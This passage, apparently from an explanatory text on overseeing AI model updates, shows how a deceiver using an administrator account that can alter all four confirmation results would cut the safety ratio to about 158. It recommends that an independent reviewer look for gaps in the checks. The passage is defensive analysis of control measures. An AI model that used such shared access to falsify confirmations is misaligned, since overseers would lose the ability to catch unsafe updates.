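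The ratio would be much lower if the overseer had missed a row. Suppose an administrator's account can still alter all four results, and a deceiver uses it to do so for one unsafe update in 200. The ratio falls to about 158. Removing the account's access to just one of the results would help, but adding a fifth confirmation that passed through the same account would not. Somebody who did not design the checks should therefore look for missing rows, and look again whenever the company changes a permission, replaces a model or moves a log.
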